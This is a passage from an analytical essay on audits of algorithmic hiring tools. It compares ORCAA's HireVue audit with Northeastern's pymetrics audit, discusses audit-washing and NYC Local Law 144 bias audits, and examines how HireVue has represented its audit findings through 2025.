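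The restriction worked in HireVue's favor during the dispute. The company quoted a favorable sentence in a press release, while Engler, who accused it of misquoting the auditors, felt unable to print what they had written. His readers had to accept the terms themselves to check his claim. By April 2022, however, HR Brew had quoted the line about the audit not being comprehensive and reported that the full report was available on HireVue's website.

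### The auditors' silence and the wider reaction

O'Neil could have settled several of these questions but did not discuss the audit publicly at the time. She declined to comment for Engler's article and told The Markup that she could not comment. She did not give a reason, but The Markup noted that nondisclosure agreements almost always cover audit reports, which may explain her answer. Engler speculated that she was unhappy with HireVue's use of the report.

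ORCAA's public conduct gives little support to that guess. On the day of the announcement, *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021) sent readers to Wired's story and HireVue's download page without correcting the company's wording. According to the press release, the two firms would also keep collaborating, which would have given ORCAA a reason to avoid a public quarrel with its client.

When VentureBeat asked about the controversy, Appel neither defended nor criticized the announcement. He suggested that people who objected to how HireVue had released the results should connect the problem to the lack of legal standards and regulatory requirements for audits. Parker also said he would welcome a standard definition of an algorithmic audit. Clear rules might well have prevented the dispute, but HireVue did not need them to quote the report accurately or repeat its caveats.

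Liz O'Sullivan, a co-founder of Arthur, a company that monitors algorithms for bias, called ORCAA's analysis "very thoughtful" but told The Markup that HireVue was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field" by turning it into marketing material. Her business depends on clients trusting such work, so she had a commercial interest in the matter but was also well placed to judge the harm.

Kahn gave the most favorable verdict in Fortune, a week after the announcement and before Engler's article appeared. He allowed that "PR damage control" might have been part of HireVue's motive, but thought the company seemed sincere about addressing bias and had set "an example other businesses should follow". He also pointed out that the alternative to such software is human judgment, which has serious faults too. Kahn reported the unfinished work on accents and the problem with short answers, but he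 described an audit of HireVue's "algorithms" and did not mention that it covered a single use case. His praise for the decision to commission an audit is compatible with Engler's criticism of the announcement, because a company can seek outside scrutiny in good faith and then oversell the result.

ORCAA put Kahn's praise on its own website. In ORCAA's *Fortune* excerpt, an ellipsis replaces the sentence about damage control.

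## Audit standards and audit-washing after the dispute, 2021–2026

Engler returned to the case in his 2021 Brookings paper and compared ORCAA's work with an audit of pymetrics, Polli's company, by computer scientists at Northeastern University. Both audits took place in 2020, and each vendor paid for its audit. Engler judged the Northeastern audit much more thorough and more open.

### The pymetrics audit

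Pymetrics has applicants play twelve short games, and a model compares their play with that of the client's best current employees. This makes the models closer to HireVue's custom assessments than to its pre-built ones. Pymetrics promised that every model would satisfy the four-fifths rule before release, with cut-offs at the 50th and 70th percentiles of scores. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) examined whether the company kept that promise, both in its software and in the work of its staff.

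The auditors received a blank template and the working code from seven client projects. The company had picked five at random from the previous six months and a sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias test. Only the seventh came with its data, and the auditors spent most of their time on it. Engler's statement that they examined seven models is true of the code, but they ran statistical tests on data from only one.

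The code calculated the pass-rate ratios correctly, and the models did not use race or sex as inputs. The auditors then simulated a dishonest client by feeding manipulated employee data into the training process, but no biased model got past the checks. They also found that the software did not stop a pymetrics data scientist from releasing an untested model. The company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

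The auditors also tested how pymetrics handled missing data. Pymetrics filled gaps in a player's record with the median value, and the auditors found that some groups had more gaps than others. When they filled the gaps by other methods and recalculated the ratios, the model still satisfied the four-fifths rule at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile.

The pymetrics audit was also narrow. Wilson and colleagues agreed beforehand not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or to test results for combinations of race and sex, such as Black women. They left out validity because, as computer scientists, they did not feel able to judge whether the games predicted job performance. They assumed that the material pymetrics gave them was representative, although they watched a live demonstration to check this.

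The university received the payment as a grant before the auditors delivered their findings. The auditors kept their planned tests secret from the company. They could publish anything except its code, data and internal manuals, but first had to give it 30 days to fix any problems. Four pymetrics employees, including Polli, are co-authors of the paper, which states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

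| | ORCAA and HireVue | Northeastern and pymetrics |
|---|---|---|
| Material examined | Documents and interviews about one use case | Code from seven client projects, data from one |
| Auditors' own tests | None reported | Attempts to defeat the bias check; recalculated ratios |
| Payment | To the audit firm | To the university, before the findings |
| Publication | HireVue released the report; O'Neil said she could not comment | Auditors free to publish, except code, data and manuals |
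| Validity | Only where it affected fairness | Outside the audit |
| Disability and accents | Discussed, with work unfinished | Outside the audit |

ORCAA asked a wider range of questions, but Northeastern produced much better evidence on the fewer questions it asked. A disabled applicant would have learned more from ORCAA's report, while Northeastern's would have been more useful to someone who doubted the vendor's word.

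### Engler's argument from incentives

Engler attributed the difference partly to money. An auditing firm is paid by the company it audits, so it needs more clients to survive, whatever its professional standards. The Northeastern researchers were also paid, but they had other financial support.

Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest, but Engler described three checks on it. Investors lose money when a company's accounts are false, so an auditor who misses a fraud loses the market's trust, as Ernst & Young did over its client Wirecard. Professional standards limit what an auditor can leave out. Auditors are also legally liable if they take part in a fraud or enable one through negligence, and public bodies review some of their work. Engler found almost none of this in algorithmic auditing. Rejected applicants seldom find out that an algorithm treated them unfairly, so a vendor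 with a biased product may not lose any business.

The argument is plausible, but a comparison of two audits can't establish it. The Northeastern team also wanted to publish research and create a model for future audits, which would have pushed it toward a more demanding method. Pymetrics agreed to this without any legal obligation, so some vendors evidently see value in a strict audit, perhaps because it sets them apart from competitors.

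Engler proposed criteria for a proper audit:

- The auditor controls publication, receives payment before delivering the results, and has no other financial relationship with the company.
- The auditor examines a representative sample of models, with direct access to some combination of data, code and trained models.
- The auditor does not assume that the company is acting in good faith.
- The published results include actual statistics on how groups rank, and not only a statement that the system meets the legal test.
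- The auditor checks whether the vendor's documentation and advertising describe the models accurately.

ORCAA's audit would fail most of these criteria, and Engler suggested that under a clear standard it might count only as "a case study or review". The pymetrics audit would fall short in places because it assumed good faith. The advertising criterion is the most relevant to the 2021 dispute but would not have prevented it, because HireVue's misleading claims were about the audit itself and came after ORCAA had finished.

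### What counts as audit-washing

Goodman and Tréhu (2022), in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, used HireVue as an example of audit-washing, a term modeled on "greenwashing". They argued that inadequate audits, or audits without clear standards, give false assurance that a company is complying with laws and norms, so the company "can claim credit without doing the work". They wrote that HireVue had marketed its product as having passed an audit, and that others then questioned the audit's scope and the auditors' independence.

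The term "audit-washing" covers both audits too weak to support their own conclusions and company accounts that claim more than the auditors found. A company can accurately report a weak audit or exaggerate the findings of a sound one. Better access to data and stricter methods would fix a weak audit but would not stop a company from exaggerating the result. To prevent that, auditors need to be free to correct the company in public, or readers need to be able to quote the report.

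HireVue mainly overstated what the audit had shown. ORCAA disclosed how narrow its audit was and where it had relied on HireVue's word, but HireVue left those limits out of its announcement. Had HireVue included them, the charge of misrepresentation would have had little basis, because a narrow audit is not audit-washing if the company describes it as narrow.

But the audit was also a weak check on HireVue's claims. ORCAA said the assessments worked "as advertised" without reporting any test of its own, so its conclusion went beyond its published evidence even before HireVue broadened that conclusion. The phrase about not doing the work fits less well, because HireVue made some real improvements after the audit.

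*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) puts more weight on the client's control. They reviewed 341 academic audit studies along with the work of consultancies, law firms, journalists, campaigners and governments, and concluded that consultancies' audits are "subordinate to client needs". They wrote that HireVue had commissioned the audit and defined its scope and the extent of its impact.

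The claim about impact is sound, because HireVue decided how to respond to ORCAA's concerns and ORCAA relied on HireVue's own account of its progress. The claim about scope goes further than the documents support, since they suggest that ORCAA's method also limited the audit to one use case. Birhane and colleagues also wrote that HireVue declared the end of facial analysis after the audit, although the phase-out had begun earlier.

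By their definition, any auditor with a contract with the company is internal, which would include the Northeastern team. That team still kept its tests secret and retained the right to publish, so the terms of the contract seem to matter more than whether there is one.

### Imperfect audits or none

Ryan Carrier, executive director of the nonprofit ForHumanity, told HR Brew in 2022 that neither vendor had undergone an audit. He called such work "a consulting gig" and would reserve the word "audit" for work by certified practitioners who apply independent standards and have "no feedback loop" to the company. ForHumanity offers a course certifying AI auditors, so it stands to gain if his view prevails.

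Applicants might have to wait longer for fixes under a strict version of Carrier's ban on feedback. ORCAA's audit led HireVue to look into very short answers, and Northeastern gave pymetrics 30 days to fix problems before publication.

MacCarthy, another expert HR Brew interviewed, thought that it would be a mistake to wait "a decade or two" for agreement on what a good audit is, and that vendors could begin with the four-fifths rule, which was "good enough for right now". This is a reasonable argument for requiring a simple check early, but it does little to justify calling the result a finding of fairness, because the rule doesn't measure whether a hiring test is valid or how it treats disabled applicants.

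### HireVue's validity audit

HireVue published the Landers audit on April 7, 2021, and wrote in the headline that it "affirms the scientific foundation" of the company's assessments. Richard Landers, an industrial psychologist, compared HireVue's methods with professional standards for hiring tests. He also took the assessments as a candidate would and sent HireVue a draft for comment. He warned that his conclusions were only as accurate as the information he had received.

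In the summary that HireVue published, Landers reported company data on 181,610 repeated assessments, taken an average of about 37 days apart. The average correlation between first and second scores was 0.72, where 1 would mean that candidates kept the same relative positions. He concluded that the video interviews met accepted standards of reliability, or consistency of measurement.

Landers was less satisfied with the human ratings used to train the models. Agreement between raters, on a common measure, ranged from 0.48 to 0.72 depending on the competency. He called these figures "a bit lower than desirable" and cited a median reliability of 0.84 in earlier research on structured interviews, though he noted that the figures might not be comparable. Low agreement matters because a model trained to imitate raters is limited by the quality of their judgments. HireVue reduced this problem by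 averaging the scores of several raters.

In its press release, HireVue quoted Landers's overall conclusion that the audit had exposed no weaknesses that "critically undermine" its approach, but did not mention the raters. This is ordinary selective promotion and less serious than the 2021 wording, because the quoted conclusion does not rule out lesser weaknesses.

HireVue later announced a research fellowship with Landers, which Parker described as a "logical extension" of the audit. An auditor who can hope for further work with a client has a reason to stay on good terms with it, which is why Engler wanted auditors to have no other financial ties to the company they audit. The fellowship does not show that the audit was biased.

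### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires bias audits of automated tools that employers use to hire or promote people for jobs in the city. Employers must obtain an audit from an independent auditor every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool, according to DCI Consulting Group's *NYC Local Law 144*. The bill predates the HireVue dispute, so the law was not a response to it.

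The audit's central figure is the impact ratio, the same kind of pass-rate ratio that HireVue used in its own bias test. Auditors calculate it by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The law's main duties do not include meeting a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and still comply. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told New York City in a comment that the law defined the ratio but not the procedures that make an audit adequate (*Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*).

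This audit is in some ways narrower than ORCAA's, since it need not consider disability, accents, people who drop out or the quality of the questions. But it produces figures that the public can read, which ORCAA's report did not.

While the city was drafting its rules, HireVue (2022) cited the ORCAA and Landers audits to the regulator as evidence of its good practice. In January 2023 it announced that it had hired DCI, a human-resources consultancy, to audit its algorithms under the law. HireVue (2023) also argued that vendors should share the responsibility for audits, which the law places on employers.

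DCI's results appear in *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue* (2023), which the drug company Pfizer posted. They cover ten assessments for interns and new graduates, a group similar to the one in ORCAA's use case, and use nationwide applicant data from 2021 and 2022. On the communication assessment, which had about 29,000 applicants, 70% of white applicants and 62% of Asian applicants scored above the bottom tier. The impact ratio for Asian applicants was 0.87.

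Most of the ratios were above 0.8, and the four below it were all for groups of fewer than 150 people. The lowest, 0.75, was for 106 Black men who took the assessment of safety and compliance orientation. Such figures are a reason to look more closely at the employers concerned, but they do not prove that any of them had a discriminatory process.

The ratios are hard to interpret because DCI calculated one for each employer's use of an assessment and then averaged them, which can hide a bad result. For example, if one employer has a ratio of 0.70 for a group and another has 1.20, DCI's method averages them on a logarithmic scale and gives √(0.70 × 1.20), or about 0.92. The combined figure looks safe even though the first employer's ratio is well below 0.8. DCI warned readers not to apply methods meant for a single employer to the combined figures. It also noted that some of the law's requirements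 did not match current professional practice.

Pfizer's version covers only the cut-off between the bottom tier and the rest, because Pfizer used that cut-off. An employer that interviews only the top tier would need the figures for the higher cut-off, where gaps between groups are often wider. DCI included both cut-offs in *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue* (2024).

A legal definition has made vendors easier to compare. According to its *Understanding Your Assessment*, pymetrics now also has a yearly audit under the law, conducted by BABL AI. Anyone can now compare the two companies' impact ratios, which was not possible with their 2020 audits, though the comparison has to account for how each auditor pooled the data.

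### Weak enforcement

The law works only if employers publish, and the city has done little to enforce this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same number and found 17 potential cases, as reported in RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

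These figures show that official findings had greatly understated the problem, although the 17 cases are only potential violations and the figures don't give a citywide compliance rate. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), city officials had particular trouble when an employer disclosed neither its use of AI nor an audit. From outside, such an employer looks the same as one that doesn't use AI.

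In *What's the NYC hiring law?*, HireVue tells customers that the law applies when an assessment's results make or "substantially" support the hiring decision. An employer could decide that its recruiters give the scores little weight and that it therefore has nothing to publish, and an applicant would have no easy way to check.

### The ORCAA verdict in 2025

More than four years after the announcement, HireVue was still quoting ORCAA's finding that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised" on fairness and bias. In its *2025 Explainability Statement*, written to help customers meet their legal duties, the company repeats that finding, calls the audit "a detailed analysis of our AI technology and algorithms", and again omits the limits the auditors stated.

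The quotation is more misleading now than it was in 2021, because the product has changed. HireVue says it updates its models about once a year and that its interview scoring now uses only the words in a transcript. ORCAA examined assessments from the spring of 2020 and could not have judged models built later, yet HireVue quotes ORCAA's verdict in the present tense.

The statement also lists other audits. In one, an unnamed "traditional audit firm" reviewed HireVue's consulting procedures and design controls in ten areas and found that the company exceeded the standard in eight and met it in two. HireVue calls this a "90% achievement rate", which would result if exceeding a standard earned one point and meeting it earned half a point. It then says that its audits together "confirmed a very high level of fairness", although the review of procedures, as HireVue describes it, did not measure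 fairness.

HireVue also reports progress on matters that ORCAA had left open. Its transcription software gets 7% to 10% of words wrong across white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, compared with 15% to 30% for competing services. The company says it also compared native and nonnative English speakers, but it does not give separate error rates for them. Candidates can refuse AI scoring and have a recruiter rate their answers instead. Although these are HireVue's own figures and descriptions, an applicant can learn more about the current product from them than from the 2020 verdict.
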